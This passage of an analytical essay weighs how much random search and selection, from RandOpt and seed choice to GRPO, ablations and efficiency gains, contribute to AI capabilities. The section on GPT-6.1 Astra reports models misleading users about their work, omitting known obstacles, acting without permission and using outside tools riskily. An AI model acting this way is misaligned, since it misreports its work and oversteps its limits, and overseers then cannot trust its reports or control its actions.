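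Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve, which they tested on a straight line. Without pretraining, none of 1,000 randomly altered copies of the network continued the line well. After pretraining on a mixture of waves, lines and other shapes, the altered copies continued the line in many different ways, some of them correct. The random changes switched the network between patterns it had already learned. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the network was already almost perfect, and the changes did not improve it.

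The paper's method, RandOpt, exploits this by making 5,000 altered copies, scoring each on 200 training examples, and keeping the best 50. All 50 copies then answer each new question, and the most common answer is used. The comparisons below show the percentage of correct answers for each method, with the same amount of computation used for training. MBPP is a set of short programming problems.

| Model and task | Original | PPO | GRPO | Evolution strategies | RandOpt (50 votes) | Evolution strategies (50 votes) |
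|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, Countdown | 10.8 | 9.9 | 10.0 | 60.3 | 63.6 | 62.5 |
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct, Countdown | 64.8 | 69.0 | 68.5 | 71.0 | 85.0 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, GSM8K | 79.8 | 83.1 | 83.2 | 85.8 | 87.1 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, Countdown | 0.1 | 14.8 | 13.0 | 14.9 | 8.4 | 11.2 |
| OLMo-3 7B base, MBPP | 29.1 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 61.8 | 40.5 | 56.8 |

RandOpt matched or beat the other methods in most of the comparisons, but it answered each question 50 times and took a vote, while PPO, GRPO and ordinary evolution strategies answered once. When Gan and Isola applied voting to the other three methods too, all three reached about 79% on Countdown with OLMo-3 7B Instruct. The reinforcement-learning results for Llama also look too low. PPO and GRPO produced no gain there, although both had greatly improved a Llama model of the same size in Qiu and colleagues' Countdown experiments.

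A single model can retain most of the benefit of voting. Gan and Isola had the 50 copies write out solutions and trained one model on the harder ones. This raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on GSM8K from 58.8% to 74.9%, close to the 76.4% that the 50 copies achieved by voting. The extra training took about 2% as much compute as the original search, but it used gradient descent, so the final model was not found by guessing alone.

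### Where the gains come from

Some of the gain comes from formatting. On GSM8K, a strict checker counts a correct answer as wrong unless it follows a particular marker. Gan and Isola broke down the 86.7% that Qwen2.5 3B scored with RandOpt under this checker. Of that, 19.0 percentage points came from questions the original model had answered correctly in the wrong format, and 12.3 points came from questions it had got wrong. RandOpt lost 0.7 points on questions the original had got right. Formatting therefore accounted for about 60% of the improvement, and for a large part of GRPO's improvement too.

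These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% under the strict checker. It scored 79.8% in the main comparison, which presumably used a more lenient checker, so better formatting may have raised scores less there. But a random change that makes a model put its answer in the right place is still an "expert" by Gan and Isola's definition, which requires only a better score.

Voting accounts for much of the rest, and it raises accuracy without making the model more skilled. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time, and no single wrong answer comes up more than 10% of the time. One attempt will usually be wrong, but the most common answer in 50 attempts will almost always be right.

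Cendra and colleagues point out how much RandOpt depends on this. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, using only the best altered copy instead of the best 50 lowered accuracy from 59.7% to 48.5% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 76.4% to 67.9% on GSM8K. The single copy still beat the original model, which scored 43.2% and 58.8%.

A winning copy's score is also partly luck. In one GSM8K run, Cendra and colleagues tested all 200 of their candidates on new questions. Among the candidates ranked highest during selection, the selection score rose from about 80% to 88%, but accuracy on the new questions stayed at about 68%. The last eight points came from how well candidates happened to suit the selection questions, which is the effect Weng warned about. Across the lower three quarters of the candidates, however, the ranking predicted accuracy on new questions.

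*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (Dufour, Gardès and colleagues, 2026) poses a more fundamental challenge. It reproduced RandOpt's gains and then tested whether the weights had to change at all. Before choosing each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. Dufour and colleagues left the weights unchanged and added a random number to each token's score. Each ensemble member had its own set of random numbers and used the same set on every question, so it consistently favored some tokens over others. The researchers then selected the best 50 members and took a vote, as in RandOpt.

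The table shows their results for OLMo-3 7B Instruct. RandOpt searched 5,000 candidates and the token-preference method 1,000. The last column gives results for the original model, which answered each question repeatedly using ordinary random sampling, without any selection.

| Task | Original | Random weight changes | Random token preferences | Voting alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
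| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| MBPP | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |

With equal numbers of candidates, the two random methods did not differ significantly on 22 of 28 combinations of model and task, and each did significantly better on three of the other six. Dufour and colleagues also approximated the effect of altering the weights as a simple shift in the scores. At the size of alteration they used, this approximation reproduced 89.7% of the resulting changes in word choice.

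Dufour and colleagues' voting results conflict with Gan and Isola's. Gan and Isola found that voting alone raised OLMo-3 7B Instruct's score on Countdown from 64.8% to only 66.8%, while Dufour and colleagues got 92.1% from a similar starting point. Differences in how the two groups sampled answers may explain the gap, but if the higher figure is right, RandOpt's large advantage on that task required no special weights.

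Selection matters more for weaker models, whose most common answer is often wrong. With a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, voting alone reached at most 34.3% on Countdown, compared with 37.4% for random weight changes. On a chemistry task, the selected copies of that model scored 24.9%, while voting alone reached at most 6.9%. But those copies scored higher because they favored one answer rather than because they were better at chemistry. They answered with the most common class of reaction 76% of the time, and always giving that answer would have scored 31.9%.

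Dufour and colleagues conclude only that the gains don't require real experts in the neighbourhood of a pretrained model; they don't claim that none exist there. Their language experiments stop at 7 billion parameters, while Gan and Isola measured the highest densities at 32 billion, so the geometric explanation may still hold for larger models.

### What random changes miss

*On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) reports a stricter search on 18 models that judged each altered copy on its own, without a vote. At each of several noise levels, the researchers made 300 altered copies, scored them on 32 questions, and retested the best 20 on 64 different questions. A copy counted as an expert if it still wrote fluently and beat the original model by at least 10 percentage points on the new questions.

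On GSM8K, the search found experts in 12 of the 18 models. On average, 20% of the retested copies qualified, but the share was 87% for Qwen2.5 3B and only 12% for the much larger Qwen3.6 27B. So size alone doesn't determine how many copies qualify, at least across different generations of models. A stronger model may also have less room for a 10-point gain.

The researchers then searched for nine specific behaviours, such as copying the input, answering in bullet points, and writing like a pirate. They found experts for only 12 of the 162 combinations of model and behaviour. No model yielded an expert at answering in French, writing like a pirate, or writing like a grumpy critic.

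The models did have some capacity for all three, which Gröger and colleagues could bring out to some degree by training one vector for each layer and adding it to the layer's output, whatever the input. They then measured each vector's working range, meaning how far they could stretch or rotate it before it lost half its effect. French, pirate and grumpy critic had the narrowest ranges. Across all nine behaviours, the random search succeeded in none of the combinations in the narrowest quarter and in 17% of those in the widest. Random search seems to find an ability when its working range is wide, while gradient descent can also find abilities with narrow ranges.

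This also helps explain how such a crude change can improve a model. Across 17 tasks, the constant vectors raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%. LoRA, a common fine-tuning method with roughly a hundred times as many trainable numbers, reached 74.5%. A vector that is the same for every question can't contain the answers, so the processing that distinguishes one question from another must come from the original model.

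### What pretraining has to supply

Gröger and colleagues traced when these abilities appear by testing saved versions of OLMo-2 7B from different points in its training. After 9 billion tokens, the added vectors already raised accuracy on text classification from 57% to 86%. On science questions, the adapted version did no better than always giving the most frequent answer until OLMo-2 had trained on about 105 billion tokens.

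They also invented rules for sorting lists of made-up words into three groups. For some rules, such as one based on the first letter, a simple formula could read the answer from the unmodified model's internal activity, and the added vectors taught the model to give it. For others, such as one based on the number of vowels, both the formula and the vectors did little better than chance. Adding a missing ability took a more flexible kind of training. A large LoRA, which can change how the model processes each input, reached 52% to 55% on the vowel rule in two models, where chance was 33%.

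When Gan and Isola ran RandOpt, a random-guessing method, on untrained networks, accuracy on Countdown stayed near zero at every size they tried. RandOpt also failed to improve a pretrained GPT-2 model with 0.1 billion parameters. For larger pretrained models, the gains levelled off as the number of guesses increased. Gan and Isola leave open whether random guessing could produce a dramatically new skill.

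Luck can still make a noticeable difference after pretraining. In one of ten runs on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, Cendra and colleagues found a copy that solved 34.5% of Countdown puzzles, compared with 15.5% for the original model and an average of 19.7% across the runs. They never found the region containing that copy again, even when they searched within the same set of directions. Part of the copy's skill at Countdown was due to chance, but nearly everything else it could do came from pretraining.

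Guessing can't replace pretraining because it supplies too little information. Picking the best of 5,000 copies supplies about 12 bits, and each further bit doubles the number of copies needed. The estimate for Pythia corresponds to about 1.2 billion bits, which is an upper limit for reproducing one network's behaviour. Even if a capable network needed only a thousandth of that, guessing would take about 2^1,200,000 tries.

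Premise 6 therefore fails in the one setting where random search on language models works. The changes to the weights are blind, but pretraining has already made useful changes common enough to find in a few thousand tries. In an untrained network, useful settings are so rare that random search finds none. Chance could still account for a small improvement in a capable model, but nothing in these experiments suggests that the model's general abilities could have arisen by chance.

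## How much selection goes into making one model

Random guessing can't replace pretraining, but developers search in more informed ways. They try different settings, compare saved versions of a model and drop some of them. In post-training, they have the model write many answers to the same question and reinforce the good ones. How much these forms of selection contribute depends on how many candidates there are and how much they differ.

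The same accounting in bits applies here as in natural selection, so picking one candidate out of N supplies at most log2(N) bits.

### Sweeps, seeds and checkpoints

In a hyperparameter sweep, developers train the same design several times with different settings and keep the settings that score best. This is generate-and-test, but seldom blind. Developers know roughly where a good learning rate lies, and the loss usually changes smoothly around it, so trying a few values is enough to find it. A sweep costs too much on the largest runs, so developers have to find the settings with smaller runs. K2-Horizon's learning-rate rule came from small networks, and the final model used the rule but none of those networks' weights.

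The random seed is a different kind of candidate, because nobody has a theory of which seed is best. It sets the starting weights and often the order of the training data, and two runs that are otherwise identical can end up with different abilities. This may help explain why, as language models get bigger, their scores on some tasks stay flat and then jump, even though their loss falls smoothly. Some researchers think that a certain size unlocks the ability, while others attribute the jump to scoring rules that give no credit for a near miss. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) propose that, at a given size, models trained with some seeds learn the task and others fail, with few in between, and that the share of successful seeds changes gradually with size.

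Suppose a network that has learned a four-way multiple-choice task scores 90%, and one that hasn't scores 25%. If the share of random seeds that produce a network that learns the task rises from 10% to 50% to 90% over three model sizes, the average score climbs steadily, from 31.5% to 57.5% to 83.5%. A laboratory that trains only one network at each size will see only scores of 25% or 90%, and may well report a jump from one to the other as a breakthrough.

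Zhao and colleagues found that changing the seed could turn a smooth trend into a sudden one, or the reverse, on multiple-choice questions, grammar, and artificial sequences longer than those in the training data. The split between seeds remained when they measured a continuous loss, so the scoring rule can't be the whole explanation.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) looks for the same randomness within training runs, using checkpoints from Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random starts at each size. Some abilities appeared suddenly and at random during training, when a network learned the attention patterns the task required. Attention is the part of a language model that sets how much each earlier token contributes to processing the current one, and a sparse pattern draws on only a few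 of those tokens.

So luck partly determines what a small model can do. Choosing among seeds is a reasonable way to get one missing ability. If 10% of seeds learn a task, ten runs have a 65% chance of including at least one that does. But this approach is impractical for getting a broad set of abilities. If a model needs 20 abilities, each of which half the seeds acquire independently, only about one seed in a million will have them all. Luck should matter less in larger models, because the share of successful seeds rises with size, although the Pythia models in the 2026 experiments are all far smaller than current commercial models.

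Checkpoints take less compute to produce than separately trained candidates, since a single run produces all of them. Developers can also return to an earlier checkpoint if later training has made the model worse. Choosing one of 100 checkpoints provides at most 6.6 bits of selection, and neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same network. The choice may still matter for a particular task, because abilities can appear abruptly while the overall loss barely changes.

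### Forecasting a large run from small ones

Weng charges that researchers report only their luckiest network. This charge rests partly on the assumption that a network trained from a single random start is unlikely to fit even the training data acceptably. If that were true of large language models, nobody could predict how a training run would turn out.

OpenAI did so for GPT-4. In its 2023 technical report on the model, the company described fitting a curve to the losses of smaller models trained in the same way:

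L(C) = aC^b + c

Here L is the final loss, C is the computation used in training, and a, b and c are constants, with b negative. The constant c is the loss that would remain with unlimited computation. Suppose c is 1 and a small run has a loss of 2. If the part of the loss above c falls by 20% with each tenfold increase in computation, then after four such increases that part is 0.8^4, or about 0.41, and the curve predicts a loss of about 1.41.

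OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from a curve fitted to models that used at most one ten-thousandth of its computation. It made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training run began, without using any partial results from that run, and the final loss was close to the prediction. OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to predict how often GPT-4 would solve a subset of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems.

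Developers have since extended this practice from checking a run to designing it. The K2-Horizon developers chose their data mix by predicting a full-size model's benchmark scores, which let them compare full-size models they never trained. In Bennett and Dietterich's terms, this moves knowledge from the test into the generator. With better forecasts, a laboratory has to train and discard fewer expensive candidates.

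But GPT-4's forecast loss was an average over many tokens, and OpenAI acknowledged that some specific abilities remained hard to predict. One example was a task that required judging whether a bet was wise regardless of how it turned out. Performance on it had fallen as models got larger, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

A model's overall performance can be predictable even when its individual abilities are not. Suppose performance is the sum of 10,000 small abilities, and a training run has a 50% chance of acquiring each one independently. The typical run would acquire 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so the total is predictable to about 1%. Real abilities surely depend on one another, which would make the total less predictable. Still, the example shows how Zhao and colleagues' results and OpenAI's forecast can both be right.

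The forecasts are strong evidence against the idea that developers get a capable base model by luck. But they do little to answer Yudkowsky and Soares, because OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss without knowing how GPT-4 would achieve it.

### Where the computing budget goes

Forecasts have not made experiments unnecessary. Laboratories still spend most of their research computing on work other than final training runs. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development computing the year before, and that only about $500 million of that went to the final training runs of released models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4.5.

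Both numbers are rough. The $5 billion comes from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. According to those reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1 billion on research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch assumed two years, so it doubled the research figure. For GPT-4.5, it assumed a run of 90 to 165 days on 40,000 to 100,000 chips, at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour. The low ends multiply to about $130 million and the high ends to about $1.2 billion.

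The pattern is not peculiar to OpenAI. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, made similar estimates for two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending when they went public:

| Company | Period of spending | R&D computing | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | Mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
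| MiniMax | Late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

MiniMax's share drops to about 12% without its video models, whose training cost is especially uncertain. The shares also measure spending rather than calculations. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably make up a larger share of the calculations.

The gap may have widened since 2024. Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's spending on research computing was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI also thinks that, counting experiments, GPT-5 took more computation to develop than GPT-4.5, even though GPT-5's final training run was smaller.

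OpenAI put 90% of its spending into something other than released models. Denain and Wu say that this covers experiments at various scales, the generation of synthetic training data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released. Only part of this spending supports the view of AI development as selection among rival models, because synthetic data goes into a model and basic research may not produce a candidate at all.

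This budget can't have paid for much selection among full-size models. Even if OpenAI had spent all of the remaining $4.5 billion on alternatives as expensive as the models it released, it would have trained nine for each one it kept, and choosing one model from ten supplies 3.3 bits of information.

Small experiments allow many more choices. If each cost a thousandth as much as the final runs, the same money would pay for about 9,000 experiments. If each experiment led to one decision to keep or drop an idea, together they would supply at most 9,000 bits, or about 1,100 characters of text. That is around a ninth of the 10-kilobyte source file in Byrnes's argument about searching for learning algorithms, and tiny compared with billions of weights. Cheaper experiments would raise the total, but they predict the large run less well.

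Engineers learn more from an experiment than whether to keep an idea. A curve showing where a run went wrong can suggest what to try next, and several such curves can support a rule like the one for learning rates. This learning isn't selection, and it is probably what most of the money is for, so Epoch's figures fit the engineering view better than a search by elimination. They also show that the engineering is heavily empirical, since a company that could work out a good model from theory wouldn't need to spend nine times as much on finding out how to train one.

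### Selecting among a model's own answers

The term "selection" fits post-training much better, because the candidates are answers, and a model can write millions of them. In the simplest method, best-of-n, the model writes n answers to a question, a checker or a second model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. The weights don't change, so nothing carries over to the next question, which makes this single-step selection. It can still be powerful. *Beyond the Best Guess* (Hayes, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) mentions that OpenAI disproved an 80-year-old geometry conjecture with a method that spread computation over many candidate proofs.

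Everything depends on how often the model gets the answer right by itself. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent attempts include at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For 64 attempts:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance that 64 attempts include a success | Attempts needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.9% | 7 |
| 1 in 100 | 47% | 69 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | About 6,900 |
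| 1 in a million | 0.006% | About 690,000 |

Rejection sampling makes the gains permanent. Developers have the model write many answers, throw away the ones that fail a check, and train the model on the rest with ordinary gradient descent. If the model learned to reproduce the surviving mix exactly, the new share of each type of answer would be

new share = old share × reward / average reward

Population geneticists use the same equation for competing strains of bacteria, with fitness in place of reward. Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct method 8% of the time and by another 2% of the time, and otherwise fails. After one round of learning to copy its correct solutions perfectly, it would use the first method 80% of the time and the second 20%.

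GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization, uses the failures as well. It samples a group of answers to one question, scores each, and compares every score with the group's average:

A_i = (r_i − average of r) / (standard deviation of r)

Here r_i is the reward for answer i. The algorithm then changes the weights to make the tokens of an answer more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if it is negative. It limits the size of each update and often adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, a group of 64 gives these values:

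| Correct answers out of 64 | A for each correct answer | A for each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 7.9 | −0.13 |
| 32 | 1 | −1 |
| 63 | 0.13 | −7.9 |
| 64 | 0 | – |

A lone success in a group of attempts is reinforced very strongly, but the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails or every attempt succeeds. With a success rate of 1%, nearly half of all groups of 64 attempts contain a success. If training then raises the rate to 10%, almost all of them do. With a rate of one in a million, the process hardly ever starts, although making 64 attempts at each of 10,000 such problems would have a 47% chance of producing at least one success.

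Sampling several answers to a question and training on their rewards comes closer to Lewontin's three conditions than anything else in the making of a model. The answers vary, they earn different rewards, and the next round's answers resemble the ones that did well because they come from the updated weights. But the answers don't copy themselves. They all come from one set of weights, which training updates with a gradient step computed by backpropagation, so reinforcing a good answer to one question also changes the answers to other questions, sometimes for the better. The variation also isn't blind. A pretrained model produces answers that already look like attempts at the problem, which is why 64 tries can be enough.

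Post-training also involves far more acts of selection than a laboratory's experiments do. A run of 1,000 updates, with 500 questions per update and 64 answers to each question, produces 32 million pass-or-fail grades. Each grade supplies at most one bit of information, and much less if nearly all the answers fail. Pretraining on 22 trillion tokens gives a model roughly 700,000 times as many corrections. But a small amount of information can have a large effect when it brings out an ability the model already has, so this ratio doesn't measure how much post-training matters.

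### Does training on rewards create abilities?

Perhaps reinforcement learning only makes a model produce reliably what it could already produce occasionally. Researchers test this with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. To estimate it for one problem, they sample n answers, count the c correct ones, and work out the chance that a random choice of k answers includes one of them:

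pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 2 correct answers out of 128, for example, pass@64 is about 75%.

Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that models trained by reinforcement learning beat their base models at pass@1 but could fall behind them at pass@k when k was large enough. In a hypothetical case, a base model solves each of ten problems 10% of the time, and after training it solves six of them 90% of the time and the other four never. Its pass@1 rises from 10% to 54%, but its pass@64 falls from 99.9% to 60%. On the paper's evidence, training selected among the base model's abilities and lost some of them.

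Chance contributes to the loss. In the example of the two correct methods, the rarer one is missing from 27% of groups of 64 answers. Both methods earn the same reward, but training reinforces only methods that appear in a group, so the common one gets more reinforcement and the rare one can die out. This resembles genetic drift, in which a variant disappears from a population by luck rather than because it was worse.

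Researchers at Nvidia replied to the pessimistic reading in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual, on logic puzzles, science and programming as well as maths. They penalised drift from a reference model, which they periodically replaced with a more recent version of the model being trained. On some tasks, the trained model succeeded where the starting model had failed in every sampled attempt. Coverage improved little or shrank on other tasks, mostly in maths, where the starting model already did well.

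Hayes and colleagues ask whether the narrowing comes from training on rewards as such or from the way reinforcement learning does it. They fine-tuned six Qwen models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on GSM8K, using both reinforcement learning and evolution strategies. Evolution strategies typically caught up with reinforcement learning by the second attempt and were ahead from then on. With enough attempts, the three older base models beat their reinforcement-trained versions, as Yue and colleagues would have predicted. The models trained by evolution strategies never fell behind their base models, up to the limit of 128 attempts. They also had better coverage than publicly available reinforcement-trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

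Qiu, who led the earlier experiments with evolution strategies on Countdown, is one of the researchers, so the group is testing its own method. The comparisons with larger models used reinforcement learning done by other groups. Measured coverage also depends on the sampling settings. Hayes and colleagues used settings that favour likely tokens and drop the least likely ones, so an answer that never appears may still have a small probability in the network. But if the result holds, the loss of rare solutions comes from common reinforcement-learning recipes, and selecting by reward does not make it unavoidable.

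None of these experiments can separate "creating" an ability from "selecting" one clearly enough to settle the dispute. A few hundred attempts can't distinguish a success rate of one in a million from zero, and a model that improves from one in a million to 90% has gained a new ability for any practical purpose. When problems have short numerical answers, allowing many attempts (a large k) also lets the base model succeed through lucky guesses, which makes it look more able than it is.

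Training in stages can reach solutions that sampling from the base model would almost never find. Suppose a proof takes ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will produce the whole proof about once in 10 billion attempts, so rewarding only complete proofs would be useless. But suppose developers first train it on easier problems that need only one or two of the steps. If its success rate on each step rises to 90%, it will complete the proof about 35% of the time. This is cumulative selection, with credit for partial success, as in Dawkins's weasel program. It may explain why *ProRL* and Yue and colleagues got such different results, since *ProRL* used longer training on more varied tasks, but neither study tested that explanation.

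### GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers can also reject a whole model after post-training. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that the model was better than GPT-6 Astra at writing and at handling complicated jobs by itself, and that it gave up less often on hard tasks. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, carried on without permission, or used outside tools when that was risky.

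These strengths and faults may be connected. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off." A model that rarely gives up is more useful, but it may also be more inclined to exceed the limits of its task. Animal breeders face a similar problem, because selecting for one trait often changes others. OpenAI had not established the cause of the faults when it announced its decision to shelve the model.

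According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI planned to find the root cause of the deception, keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behaviour. The release test eliminated a product, but the pretrained network, which held most of what the model knew, stayed in use. The K2-Horizon developers also treated their test failures as faults to repair.

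*OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (Bloomberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, but does not say whether Astra shares a base with the shelved model, GPT-6.1. The two announcements came 50 days apart, and OpenAI had paused training on its most capable systems for part of that time. Epoch estimates that GPT-4.5's main training run took at least 90 days, so OpenAI would probably have had to start training an entirely new base before it rejected GPT-6.1.

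The repair seems to have been incomplete. Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety report, which found that GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". The same was true of the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol. Inaccurate reporting was one of the two faults that had kept GPT-6.1 from release. OpenAI has not published a comparison that would show whether GPT-6.2 reports its work more accurately than GPT-6.1 or whether the company accepted a similar fault the second time.

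## Selection among methods in AI research

A laboratory that trains a new model takes most of its methods from earlier work, its own or others'. Researchers have tried many network designs, training algorithms and rules for choosing a model's size, and dropped most of them. So selection could matter more for methods than for the models that any one laboratory builds.

### Deep learning as cultural evolution

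Kaznatcheev and Kording compare an AI method to caffeine. Caffeine keeps people awake because its 24 atoms happen to fit a receptor in the brain, and hardly any other arrangement of 24 atoms would. Chemistry explains how the molecule works, but we need its history to explain why such an unlikely molecule exists. Coffee plants evolved it as a defence against insects whose brain chemistry is partly like ours, and people later adopted the plant. Kaznatcheev and Kording want a similar history for deep learning, because analysing an algorithm can show how it works but not why researchers ended up with it.

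They connect this to a theorem that no learning algorithm beats all the others across every possible problem. A method that does well on real images and text must therefore have built-in assumptions that suit such data. They argue that the field acquired many of these assumptions by keeping methods that worked, so a current method draws on data from both its training set and the record of past successes and failures that shaped its design.

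Their evidence for heredity and selection is thin, because they describe traits spreading and fading without counting any. They suggest that others use the open archive of papers to estimate how heritable each trait is. They think rejected papers would be especially informative, because selection works by elimination. Without such counts, we can't tell whether a method spread because it performed better or because a famous laboratory used it.

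Even a complete count of who copied what would not show how much of the field's progress came from selection. An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates selection from changes made during copying:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(wΔz)/w̄

Here z is the quality of a method, w is the number of later papers that adopt it, and Δz is the change in quality from the original to the adopted version. Bars and E mark averages. Suppose half the papers use a method of quality 10 and half use one of quality 12, and the better method gets twice as many adopters. Selection then raises the average from 11 to about 11.33. If each adopter also improves its method by 1 point, the average reaches 12.33, and three quarters of the gain comes from the improvements. In biology the second term tends to be small or negative because mutations harm more often than they help, but in research it could easily be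 the larger term.

Kaznatcheev and Kording recognise that new ideas in deep learning don't look random, but argue that the effects of mutations on organisms aren't uniformly random either. A developing body adjusts to changes in its parts through mechanisms they call developmental deconstraints. For example, blood vessels grow in response to signals from cells that need oxygen, so a mutation that enlarges a muscle doesn't need a second mutation to supply it with blood.

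Kaznatcheev and Kording's best example from AI is automatic differentiation, software that works out gradients. When Kording built neural networks in 2002, he had to write separate code for the loss and its gradient, and any mismatch could ruin the model. Twenty years later, Kaznatcheev could write just the loss. More of a researcher's experiments now produce a working network, and they suggest this may be one reason the field sped up. That is plausible, but people built automatic differentiation to solve a problem they understood, so although it made trial and error easier, it isn't obviously a product of trial and error itself.

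### Comparing ablations with mutations

Spiro (2026), in *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*, tried to supply the missing numbers. He collected 935 ablations from 161 papers. In an ablation, researchers remove or change one component of a network and measure the difference in performance. Spiro treats each ablation as a mutation and divides the change in score by the original score to get its effect on fitness. His main analysis covers 568 "major" ablations, which removed a component entirely:

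| | Harmful | Neutral | Beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI networks, component removed | 68% | 19% | 13% |
| Bacteriophage φ6 (a virus) | 72% | 24% | 4% |
| Yeast | 60% | 37% | 3% |
| Fruit fly | 52% | 45% | 3% |

Spiro estimates that 1% to 6% of mutations are beneficial across the organisms he considered. He also finds that effects are distributed similarly in AI and biology, with many small effects and a long tail of very harmful ones. He concludes that the set of possible designs determines the shape of the distribution, whatever mechanism searches it, and that the higher beneficial share in AI measures the advantage of directed search over blind search.

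But removing a part is not a random mutation, and the 13% doesn't measure what Spiro says it does. Researchers usually run an ablation to show that a component is useful, so they expect the score to fall. If it rises, the designers had included a component that made the network worse, so a high share of beneficial removals would reflect their mistakes rather than their successful ideas. The sample also includes only designs good enough to publish and ablations that the researchers chose to report.

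The way Spiro collected the data raises another problem. He gathered 140 ablations by hand from landmark papers and used a language model to extract the other 795. None of the hand-collected removals was beneficial, compared with 15.3% of the extracted ablations. Spiro attributes the difference to substitutions in the extracted set, which can improve a network. But substitutions can't explain why 13% of the 568 major ablations were beneficial, because all of those are removals. If the 568 include the 140 hand-collected cases, the roughly 74 beneficial removals must all be among the other 428, a rate of about 17%. At that rate, the chance of finding none in 140 independent cases is below 1 in 100 billion.

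So the two collections differ in some other way. Landmark papers may contain fewer useless components. The language model may also have misread some results, and Spiro's formula doesn't account for measures such as error rate, where lower is better. Any such result entered without correction would make a harmful removal look beneficial.

The biological data also have gaps. Spiro had measurements of individual mutations for only two of the biological systems. For the rest, he generated artificial samples from published summaries, including those for fruit flies and yeast, the closest matches to AI in shape. The AI value of one shape parameter, 0.65, is slightly above the biological range of 0.2 to 0.6, though he describes it as falling within that range.

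Spiro asks whether removing parts from a Boeing 737 would give the same curve. Tests that deliberately damage software show a similar skew, and he accepts that the curve alone might only show that a machine has interdependent parts. His argument relies on the curve appearing together with two other patterns. The cumulative number of named network designs follows an S-shaped curve, and researchers independently invented 14 features, including attention, three to five times each. However, many kinds of growth produce an S-curve, and AI researchers read one another's work, so Spiro treats his counts of independent inventions as upper limits. His ablation data describe how finished designs respond to damage, which reveals little about how people arrived at those designs.

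### Where the efficiency gains came from

The history of the field's improvements is better evidence. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better methods had cut the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance by a factor of about 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to rebuild that total from its parts in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, they did not find that it came from hundreds of small improvements, each kept because it helped a little.

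The researchers measured each change by its compute-equivalent gain, which is 5× if a new method needs a fifth of the computation to match an old one. In small networks, most individual changes gave less than 2×. Their gains also overlapped. Multiplying them predicted that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the kind of recurrent network that was standard before 2017, but the measured figure was 7.9.

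The advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, however. It reached 29× when Gundlach and colleagues required a lower loss, and they extrapolate it to about 77× for the computing budgets of 2017. One other change also mattered more at larger scales. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues published a rule for dividing computation between a larger model and more data, and it gave too little weight to data. Hoffmann and colleagues corrected it in 2022 in their work on a model called Chinchilla. Gundlach and colleagues estimate these gains at the scale of 2023:

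| Change | Gain | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Rebalancing model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| All the other changes they counted | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The shares use logarithms because the gains multiply.

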